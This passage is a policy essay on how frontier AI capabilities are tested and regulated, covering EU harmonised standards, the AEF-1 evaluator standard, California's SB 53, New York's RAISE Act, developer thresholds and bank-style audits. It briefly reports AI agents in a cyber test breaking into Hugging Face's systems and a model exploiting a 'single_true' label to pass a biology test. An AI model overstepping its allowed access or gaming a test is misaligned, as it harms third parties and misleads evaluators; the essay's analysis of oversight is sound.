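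Companies can often build tests faster than governments, and Fenkell says Scale could repeat the process in any field that officials choose. But test-makers have other customers. Scale built its business on preparing training data for AI developers, and Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. These ties need not bias a benchmark, but a company that sells both training data and tests would have to keep the two strictly apart, and a rival of Meta might reasonably object to a legal test that Scale wrote.

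An institute can defend buying test questions more easily than buying test results. It could pay several companies for tasks, mix them with its own, set the scoring rule and token limit, and do the final runs itself, so that no supplier would know the whole test. It would still need staff who can recognise a faulty task or weak elicitation, and they are the hardest to hire. With a few dozen people, CAISI could probably check a contractor's chemistry questions, but it would struggle to do the same in four fields and replace the tasks twice a year.

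## Can standards bodies write the test methods?

Governments that can't hire enough testers may be able to leave some of the work to standards bodies. The EU's AI Act takes this approach in its rules for *high-risk* AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. CEN and CENELEC write the standards through a joint AI committee, JTC 21. Their members are the national standards bodies of the EU countries and several neighbours.

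### How a standard gains legal weight

EU product laws usually state a result and leave out the technical details, so that lawmakers don't have to amend them whenever the technology changes. For example, the AI Act requires a high-risk system to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that harmonised standards are the Act's main way of supplying the missing details.

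The Commission starts the process with a formal request, and it asked CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023. JTC 21 drafts the text, and the national bodies comment and vote on it. If the Commission accepts the finished standard, it publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply only after that publication, which is called the *presumption of conformity*. An authority that thinks the company has still broken the rules has to show why.

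Companies may still choose another method. Suppose a harmonised standard on model evaluation required testers to switch off refusals, run every task ten times and keep full records. A provider that did this would be presumed to comply with that part of its duties. A provider that ran each task three times could also comply, but it would have to convince the AI Office that three runs were enough.

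No such standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet. The Act allows for one, and providers can rely on the code of practice until one exists. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), lawmakers turned to a code because formal standardisation did not suit their short timetable.

Under Article 41, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can write *common specifications* itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver a text that falls short of the request or does not protect fundamental rights well enough. Following these specifications also gives a presumption of conformity. A provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

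### The delay to the high-risk rules

The standards bodies missed their deadline of August 2025, according to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*. In mid-2026, Gardhouse and colleagues expected the standards in the fourth quarter of that year, about three and a half years after the request.

Lawmakers responded by postponing the duties. The Digital Omnibus moved the rules for systems in sensitive fields such as employment and education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Gardhouse and colleagues call the late standards a key factor in this decision. The Commission does not appear to have used its fallback first. Using it would have required the Commission to find the same kind of experts and settle the same technical questions while it was also setting up the AI Office.

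This timetable is far too slow for capability tests. Neither SWE-bench Verified nor FrontierMath Tier 4 existed when the Commission sent its request in May 2023, and both had lost most of their value by September 2026. A committee that started writing a standard around either benchmark the day it was released could have finished after the benchmark was obsolete.

The comparison is a little unfair to JTC 21, which had to cover risk management, data quality, human oversight and other subjects across many industries. A standard for one kind of hacking test would probably take less time. But even a short standard is slow to change. A new edition needs another round of drafting and voting, and another Commission decision because the Official Journal refers to a particular edition. American agencies face a similar limit when they incorporate a private standard by reference.

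The delay also shows the danger of making a duty depend on a standard that nobody has written. The duties for models with systemic risk began on schedule in August 2025 because the 10²⁵ FLOP presumption was already in the Act and the code of practice was ready. If the trigger had instead been a harmonised capability test, lawmakers would have had the same reason to postpone those duties.

### Methods, questions and thresholds

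The draft standard on accuracy shows that a committee can agree on how to choose, measure and validate accuracy metrics and on what to document. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that it gives no concrete benchmark or threshold for deciding when a system is accurate enough to sell.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a skin cancer app that claims 99.8% accuracy. If 20 people in a group of 10,000 have melanoma, an app that always answers "no" is right 9,980 times, or 99.8% of the time, but misses every cancer. Another app might find 18 of the 20 cancers and wrongly alarm 200 healthy people. Its accuracy is only 98%, but most patients would prefer it. A standard can require the maker to report both kinds of error, but deciding how many false alarms are worth one detected cancer is a value judgement. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard to leave such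 judgements to providers and, in the end, to enforcement agencies, because standards committees usually avoid hard value judgements and scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses.

American standards work has a similar limit. NIST plans to draft a standard on AI testing and hand it to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. In its outline, NIST says it does not expect the draft to prescribe particular test methods, because they are changing so fast.

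The same division applies to trigger evaluations.

| Part of the test | Suited to a standard? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running the test: number of attempts, software versions, records | Yes | The rules work for any set of tasks |
| Reporting | Yes | Readers need the same facts about every test |
| Evaluator's access and independence | Yes | These depend on contracts and organisation, which change slowly |
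| Elicitation | Partly | A standard can demand a serious, documented effort, but the best techniques change within months |
| Questions | No | Models outgrow them, and publishing them spoils the test |
| Threshold | No | It decides how much risk the public bears and who pays to reduce it |

Good procedures can prevent some disputes over results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that evaluators record a plan before testing, including the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they need. It also recommends that they document any later changes and report planned and exploratory tests separately. A regulator could then see whether an evaluator had decided how to treat cheating before or after it knew the score.

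The paper also proposes that "insufficient evidence" be a valid finding. Suppose a developer won't provide a version of its model with refusals removed, and the model then declines 80% of the hacking tasks. A report that gave only the score would make the model look harmless. Under the proposal, the evaluator would state that it could not judge the model's hacking ability, so the developer would gain nothing by withholding access. The law would still have to specify the consequence of such a finding, for example that the regulator treats the threshold as met until the developer cooperates.

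A standard could go further and describe the properties of an acceptable test without naming one. It might require at least 100 unpublished tasks, ten attempts at each, and new tasks once the best model solves 90% of them. This would keep the standard useful as the questions changed. However, two tests that met these requirements could still rank the same models differently, as in the example where computer tasks replaced maths, so someone would still have to choose the official test.

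### AEF-1, a standard for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a standard called *AEF-1: Minimum operating conditions for independent third party AI evaluations*. It sets minimum conditions for how outside evaluators work, whichever capability they test. The forum's founding members are METR, Transluce, RAND, SecureBio, Meridian Labs, the Collective Intelligence Project, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

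Operating conditions need a standard because developers and evaluators otherwise negotiate them one contract at a time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with evaluators who work inside a developer, names four areas that such a contract should cover:

- **Access rights:** which versions of the model, documents and staff the evaluator can use.
- **Security and information handling:** how the evaluator protects what it sees, without the developer controlling its notes and records.
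- **Independence and conflicts of interest:** for example, replacing evaluators from time to time so that they do not grow too close to one company.
- **Legal protection:** a *safe harbor*, which is a promise that the developer will not take legal action over good-faith testing.

The time and access an evaluator gets can change a score. An evaluator with three days and the public version of a model will usually find less than one with three weeks and a version without refusals. If every developer has to offer the same minimum time and access, a company can't get a lower score by offering worse conditions than its rivals. The minimum can't cover everything, though. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that evaluators may need kinds of access that nobody foresaw, and that granting that access too quickly could expose sensitive systems.

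AEF-1 came from a small group of organisations that do similar work, which makes agreement easier than in a committee representing whole countries and industries. It also has less legal weight, because the AI Office's endorsement does not create a presumption of conformity. Only a common specification, or a harmonised standard with a reference in the Official Journal, does that. Providers still have a practical reason to follow AEF-1, since the Office that endorsed the provisions also reviews providers' evaluations.

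None of the founding members builds frontier models, which is an advantage. But evaluators also have an interest in the rules, because a standard that requires access for outside evaluators increases demand for their services. The field is also small, and *Key Institutional Considerations* cites research that describes "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of frontier companies, and warns of a "monoculture" in how both groups think about AI risks. Even a financially independent evaluator can therefore overlook the same dangers as a developer.

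### Who writes the standards

JTC 21's members come largely from industry, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. Universities and civil society groups may take part, but few do, often because they lack money or do not know that they can. Committee work takes years of meetings. A large company can pay an engineer to attend them all, but a charity with five employees usually can't.

Companies also influence standards through formal comments. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, asked NIST to add separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models to its draft standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The Forum offered its own series of reports, including one on risk thresholds, as a source of existing practice. The request is partly sensible, since the Forum's members have run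 more of these tests than almost anyone else, but it would also make the leading developers' current habits the measure of good practice. NIST will have limited power to resist such influence later, because it expects to have no more say over the final standard than a typical contributor to a national body of ISO and IEC.

Abdu and Jacobs (2026) criticise company influence more broadly in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*. They argue that companies describe their own evaluations in the language of standards, which gives the evaluations unearned authority. In their account, a standard is technical, rests on consensus, and draws on experts in the subject, often through a recognised body. Most AI evaluations have only the first of these features. A company or research group usually releases a benchmark without consulting the people at risk, and with little attention to conflicts of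 interest.

Other industries agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether products meet it, but with AI the evaluations come first and take the place of the missing standard. Because there are so many evaluations and no agreement on which are appropriate, a company can choose those that suit it. Abdu and Jacobs add that talk of standards can delay regulation. They cite testimony to the US Senate in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI with cars and aircraft, said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and called for funding for measurement. In their view, his testimony made further technical research by the industry's own experts look like the first priority.

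Abdu and Jacobs want standards to be written before evaluations, with the public interest represented in the writing of both. Their essay relies on company statements, policy documents and the history of standards, so it explains how the borrowed authority works but not how often it changes a regulator's decision. Their recommended order is also hard to follow strictly for frontier models. METR learned how much a result can depend on the treatment of cheating by testing GPT-5.6 Sol, and a committee that met beforehand might never have thought to write a rule about it. A more workable approach would let researchers experiment freely but require an agreed method before a result can trigger a legal duty.

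They do not think formal standardisation would solve the problem either. Large companies have supported complicated standards to make it harder for smaller competitors to enter a market, and have used research funding and committee seats to steer the outcome.

Companies still have influence when no standard exists, however. Just Security argues that if the law is also vague, the provider decides what it requires. The company writes documents explaining why its system is accurate or safe enough, and the first regulators and judges to consider the question start from those documents. The Dutch tax authority, for example, used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. No published standard defined an acceptable error rate, so nothing outside the agency forced it to correct the system early.

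Providers don't have complete control. Just Security acknowledges that a court or regulator may later reject what a provider wrote, and the AI Office can run its own evaluation of a model with systemic risk. But a regulator with few staff will find it easier to check a provider's work against a published method than to invent a method during an investigation.

Just Security also describes a case in which public bodies did set a threshold. US law forbids hiring practices that disadvantage people by race or sex without justification, but it does not specify how to measure the disadvantage. In 1978 federal agencies issued guidelines that generally treat a test as suspect if one group's pass rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. The guidelines were specific enough for a regulator to apply. Nearly five decades later they still govern AI hiring tools, although the agencies wrote them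 with paper-and-pencil tests in mind.

### Private standards as public law

Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have given harmonised standards a more public character. *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) arose from a Dublin youth centre whose floors and ceilings cracked because the stone beneath it contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the European standard for such stone. The Court ruled that it could interpret the standard because a harmonised standard is part of EU law, even though a private body writes it. The Commission requests and supervises the standard, which has legal effect only once the Commission publishes its reference.

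If a harmonised standard for AI testing said that evaluators must make "reasonable efforts" at elicitation, judges could therefore have the final say on what those words mean. Whether they could strike down the content of a standard as unsound is less settled. The Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish court on how to prove that the stone breached the contract. So a developer that followed an AI standard might satisfy the AI Office and still be open to a customer's claim.

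The second case concerned public access to standards. Standards bodies earn part of their income by selling copies, so a person may have to pay to read a text with legal effects. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower court agreed. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and that people's need to read the law to know their rights and duties outweighed the commercial interests. The judgment concerned requests for documents and did not abolish copyright in standards.

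This openness is good for a test method but would ruin a held-out test, because anyone could ask the Commission for questions included in the text of a harmonised standard. The Commission might refuse to release dangerous biology questions, because EU rules on access to documents have a separate exception for public security. It would then be enforcing a legal text that the public could not read, which is the situation the Court objected to. A standard can avoid this by publishing the method and leaving the questions with a government institute. In guidance that AISI has summarised, Canada's AI safety institute similarly recommends that evaluators explain their aims and methods as openly as possible but withhold details such as sensitive weapons data.

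### The case for standards bodies

Supporters of standards bodies can point out that no single institution has all the knowledge needed to write the tests. A good biology test needs virologists, statisticians, security specialists and people who know how to get the best performance out of a model. The UK's AISI has some of these people, while a legislature has almost none. A standards committee can also borrow experts whom a government could not afford to hire full-time, because their employers keep paying them.

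Consensus procedures also improve the text. Abdu and Jacobs describe ISO's rules for voting, balancing the groups represented and dealing with opposing views. A developer that writes its own safety framework does not have to answer objections from rivals or critics. A company is also more likely to accept a method it helped to agree on, and less likely to challenge it in court. But committees tend to agree on what nobody strongly opposes, which favours general wording.

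The strongest advantage may be international reach. Developers sell the same model in many countries. With a shared method, they wouldn't have to run slightly different tests for each government, and one country could more easily accept another's results, as chemical regulators do with laboratory data. Public institutes have begun to work on such methods. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The network, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The guidance isn't binding, but a formal standards body could build on it. AISI reports that participants in the network's discussions had not settled how flexible a template for evaluation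 reports should be.

Membership in the network does not guarantee equal influence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) asks who defines the harms, tasks, metrics and scoring in joint tests, and who controls the computing power and access to models. Most members are rich countries. In a joint test of AI agents, Kenya had access to models through the exercise itself, and the public record does not show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. The paper recommends giving each participant its own model access and computing power under written, multi-year terms. Without that access and computing power, a country could approve an international test method that it cannot try out itself.

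## What happens when developers choose their own tests?

California and New York have passed laws for the largest AI developers without an agreed test of dangerous capabilities. The laws require these developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

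Governor Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York largely copied it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment gave RAISE SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

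### What developers must write and publish

Both laws define the harm and let the developer decide which abilities could cause it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

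The framework must explain how the company defines and assesses the thresholds that show whether a model could pose such a risk, and it may set several tiers of thresholds. It must also describe the safeguards based on the results, the review before a release or extensive internal use, and the use of outside assessors. According to the CalMatters page on the bill, California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects. New York's requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which gives an official slightly better grounds to reject a vague framework.

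With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outsiders were involved. It may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Every three months, it also sends officials a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of the models.

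### What an official may object to

In New York, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false or misleading statement, does not report a serious incident, or breaks its own framework. California's list is almost the same, and neither list includes choosing a bad test.

Suppose a company's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model solves 90% of a hacking benchmark, and the attorney general thinks 60% would be safer. She has no grounds to sue over the threshold. If a model scores 92% and the company releases it with the old safeguards, she can sue because the company broke its framework. If the company reports the 92% as 85%, she can sue over the false statement, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

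A developer may also raise the threshold from 90% to 95%. It has to publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days, so if it makes the change just before a release, the public may not learn about it until the model is in use. The laws do not require anyone to accept the justification.

Penalising developers for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to make vague ones. If a company promises to act when a model scores 90% on a test, a regulator can show that it broke that promise by doing nothing at 92%. A breach is much harder to show if the company promises to act when "expert judgement indicates a material increase in risk". A company can also limit which promises the law enforces by putting voluntary ones in a separate document. Anthropic, for example, has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to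 meet SB 53.

The version of RAISE that New York lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have judged the release itself. The amended act has no such rule. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the act and require more reporting, but this power probably does not extend to setting capability thresholds. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as "very light-touch". In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of a model.

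### OpenAI puts GPT-6 Astra in its highest cyber tier

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each danger it tracks. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit *zero-days* (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

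On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra met this threshold. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and two days later it began to release the model.

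OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI then built a version with 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and used two previously unknown flaws.

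The company's security experts also had Astra try to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also found several flaws in the operating system and gained full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

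Irregular, an outside security company, ran its own tests. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

These results leave room for disagreement. OpenAI describes two hardened targets that Astra broke, while the threshold refers to "many". A company looking for a reason to stay at High could have relied on Irregular's findings. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, which had drawbacks for the company. It at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the new safeguards may also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

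OpenAI released the model despite the finding. Its framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI also made that judgement. *Path to Astra* (2026) supports it with evidence that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. The paper does not give a refusal rate below which OpenAI would have withheld the model. OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training had a different cause. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

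### Anthropic keeps Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, the company treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

In placing Opus 5.5 below its CB-2 threshold, Anthropic relied on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had already placed there. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. The finding changed little, because Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same biological safeguards it already applied to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

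Comparing each model with the previous one is efficient, but several small steps can add up to a large one. The starting point was also uncertain. Anthropic had described its CB-2 judgement as much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 it acknowledges some uncertainty about that model's judgement too. The remaining weaknesses are therefore the strongest part of the argument, because they do not depend on how the previous model was classified.

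Two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Anthropic made the final decision. The system card's summary cites outside tests to support its conclusion about automated AI research, but cites none for its conclusion about weapons.

### How precise are the thresholds?

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Published cut-offs | Basis for the 2026 finding |
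|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber Critical | Exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems alone, or devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets | None | Reached: expert-led attacks, benchmarks, outside tests |
| OpenAI, biology High | Give novices meaningful help with known severe threats | One for each of four tests | Treated as reached: three of four passed |
| OpenAI, biology Critical | Help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process alone | One for each of four tests | Not reached: none passed |
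| Anthropic, CB-1 | Help make known weapons | None in the summary | Treated as reached |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Help make new weapons | None in the summary | Not reached: comparison with Mythos 5.1 and remaining weaknesses |

OpenAI's biology thresholds are the easiest to check. In one test, models answer 322 questions about failed virology experiments. SecureBio, the nonprofit that wrote the test, gave it to 36 virologists, and OpenAI set its cut-off at about the 80th-percentile expert's score of 31%. Astra scored 55.8%.

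The scoring rule could still change a result. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge with a cut-off of 80%, Astra answered 38 questions correctly (63%) and declined 16. OpenAI counts refusals as successes because it wants to know what the model could do, and this raised the score to 90%. SecureBio excludes refused questions, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Both adjusted scores are above the cut-off, but the raw score is below it. Outsiders can see this only because OpenAI published both its raw and adjusted scores.

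Numerical cut-offs can also look more exact than they are. OpenAI set three of the four cut-offs for its Critical biology tests partly from a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls them preliminary and expects to change them. Most of the tests measure harmless substitutes for the dangerous skill, such as predicting how mutations affect a human protein. A model could score below all four cut-offs and still help an expert in some way that nobody tested.

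Anthropic's broader judgement might catch such a model, because its staff can consider anything they notice, but an outsider can't recalculate it. The blogger thezvi makes a related complaint in *Claude Opus 5*, that models have saturated Anthropic's autonomy tests and the company is now "going on vibes".

### Reasons to let developers choose

Developers have better access to their models than anyone else. OpenAI could test a version of Astra with its refusals removed, run it with up to 64 helper agents, and read transcripts of its reasoning. In one biology test, a model had to identify which of five candidate proteins worked, without being told how many did. The transcripts showed that some earlier versions of the model had inferred that only one did from a software label containing "single_true". Someone who saw only the scores would probably have missed this.

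Developers can also replace tests quickly, within a single release. For Astra, OpenAI dropped three cyber tests, two because models had saturated them, and used four public benchmarks and two of its own.

Both advantages are reasons to let developers build and run tests, but not to let them set the threshold, which determines how much risk the public bears.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

One objection is that a company benefits when its model stays below its own threshold. The Astra decision is evidence that companies do not always act on this incentive, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI could still sell the model, and the "Critical" label was also a sign to customers that it was exceptionally strong. The incentive to stay below a threshold would be stronger if crossing it meant not releasing the model at all.

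From 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or release if its safeguards were not ready for a model's abilities. In February 2026 the company replaced that policy with version 3.0, under which it would no longer pause on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version also gives less weight to strict yes-or-no thresholds and more to an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports on all its models.

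Anthropic gave three serious reasons for the change. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the old rules were unclear when they mattered most. A company that paused alone might leave the lead to less careful rivals, which could make the world less safe. And one company may be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against theft by a foreign state, without government help. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

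The argument about rivals has some force, and OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. But the argument supports a rule that binds every company, rather than reliance on each company's own thresholds. Under SB 53 or RAISE, a company that puts a pause in its framework could remove it for the same reasons, as long as it published them. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a company changed a threshold because it was badly designed or because its next model was about to cross it. The first model that Anthropic assessed under version 3.0 was Mythos Preview, a large step up in ability, though the timing does not prove a motive.

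Anthropic has continued to change its thresholds. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), version 3.3 had reworded CB-2 by early July, a change Anthropic calls a clarification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for new weapons and automated AI research. Anyone judging whether Anthropic's models have come closer to CB-2 since February has to account for changes in the threshold as well as in the models.

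Comparing companies is even harder. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology and Anthropic's CB-2 both concern new weapons, but OpenAI uses four scored tests and Anthropic makes an overall judgement. Anthropic's card reports its cyber tests separately from the assessments under its scaling policy, and its summary names no cyber threshold like OpenAI's. If both companies had built Astra, only one of them might have announced that the model had crossed a threshold.

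### What banks did with their own models

Banks have been measuring their own risks for much longer than AI developers have. International rules require a bank to hold capital in proportion to its *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which a safe loan counts for less than a risky one. With an 8% requirement, a €100 million loan weighted at 50% needs €4 million of capital. Since 1996 supervisors have let large banks use their own models to measure trading risk, and the Basel II agreement of 2004 extended this to the risk that borrowers default. The reasons were similar to those for letting AI developers choose their own tests. Banks knew their own assets best, and a simple formula would treat very different loans alike.

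The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes these rules, checked the results in two studies published in 2013. In the first, large banks calculated the capital needed for identical hypothetical trading portfolios. For the most diversified portfolio, their answers ranged from €13 million to €34 million. Some of this gap arose because supervisors had ordered certain banks to multiply their results by a larger factor.

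In the second study, 32 banks assessed the risk of lending to the same governments, banks and companies. Differences in their assessments could move a bank's capital ratio by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction from a 10% benchmark, though 22 of the 32 banks stayed within 1 point. The Committee also estimated that up to three quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights came from real differences in what they owned. The models were therefore useful, but two banks with the same loans could report noticeably different levels of safety.

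Differences alone do not show that banks were favouring themselves, but the economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found stronger evidence of this in German loan data. Banks that used their own models systematically underreported risk, and those that stood to gain most underreported it more.

In December 2017 the Committee added an *output floor*. A bank may still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5% of the total under the standard formula. Suppose the standard formula gives €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and the bank's models give €60 billion. The bank must now use €72.5 billion, and with an 8% requirement its required capital rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. The Committee also stopped banks from using their own models for some risks. Under its timetable, the full floor takes effect in 2028, 15 years after the two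 studies, and some jurisdictions will take longer.

Like the banks, AI developers know more than their supervisors and benefit from a low risk estimate, and methods that seem reasonable can give different answers. The bank studies suggest an inexpensive experiment in which a regulator asks every large developer to run its own cyber and biology tests on the same openly available model and report which tier of its framework the model would reach. If one company put the model in its highest tier and another in its lowest, the regulator would know, without seeing anyone's secret test questions, that the tiers were not comparable.

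A floor would be harder to copy, because banking supervisors already had a standard formula, while no accepted standard test of dangerous AI capabilities exists. A government institute could provide a common test, and a developer's own tests could then add duties but never remove any that the common test triggers. Until an institute can maintain such a test, training compute could serve as a cruder floor for light duties.

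Supervisors also check banks' trading models against actual losses, a check that AI developers mostly do not face. A trading model predicts a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred, or two or three times in 250 trading days. If losses exceed the prediction five times or more in that period, the supervisor raises the bank's capital requirement. No one can check a biological weapons threshold this way, because the harm is rare and nobody would want to wait for it. Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face can show that a company misjudged its models, but they are too few to measure how often its tests are wrong.

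Bank supervisors also have more power over banks than regulators have over AI developers. A bank needs permission to use its own model to calculate its capital requirements, and the supervisor can refuse permission, demand changes to the model or withdraw permission later. Under SB 53 and RAISE, a developer can rely on its own test without asking anyone for approval.

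## Can licensed auditors check the developers' tests?

Bank supervisors approve a bank's model before the bank may rely on it. Auditors of AI developers usually begin work after the developer has chosen its tests, run them and perhaps released the model. Audits leave the technical work to the people who know the model best, while giving an outsider a chance to catch errors and false reports. How much the outsider catches depends on what the law requires auditors to check.

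### Compliance, adequacy and reproduction

Suppose a company promises in its framework to apply stronger safeguards to any model that solves at least 25 of 50 hacking tasks. Its new model solves 21, and the company releases it with ordinary safeguards.

In a *compliance* audit, the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework. The company passes if the logs show that staff tested the right version, ran every task and reported the 21 honestly.

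In an *adequacy* audit, the auditor judges whether the framework was good enough. The auditor might object that the tasks are easier than real attacks, or that a model that solves 40% of them is already useful to criminals. A company could fail this audit even if it did everything its framework promised.

In a *reproduction* audit, the auditor reruns the test to see whether the result holds. If the auditor gives the model better tools and it solves 27 tasks (54%), the developer should have applied the stronger safeguards, even though its records are accurate. Chance alone can move a score by several tasks, so the law would also have to specify when the auditor's result replaces the developer's.

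### The state laws

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the act's first duties take effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). MultiState notes in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* that the delay gives auditors time to build expertise, and that similar audit duties were dropped from the California and New York laws.

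The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

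The Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its framework, so the company in the example would pass. The audit still fills a gap in the California and New York laws. Under those laws, an attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework, but first has to learn that it did. A bill in the New York State Senate would add a similar check to New York's law. But a compliance audit is only as strict as the framework, so auditors can find few violations of a vague one.

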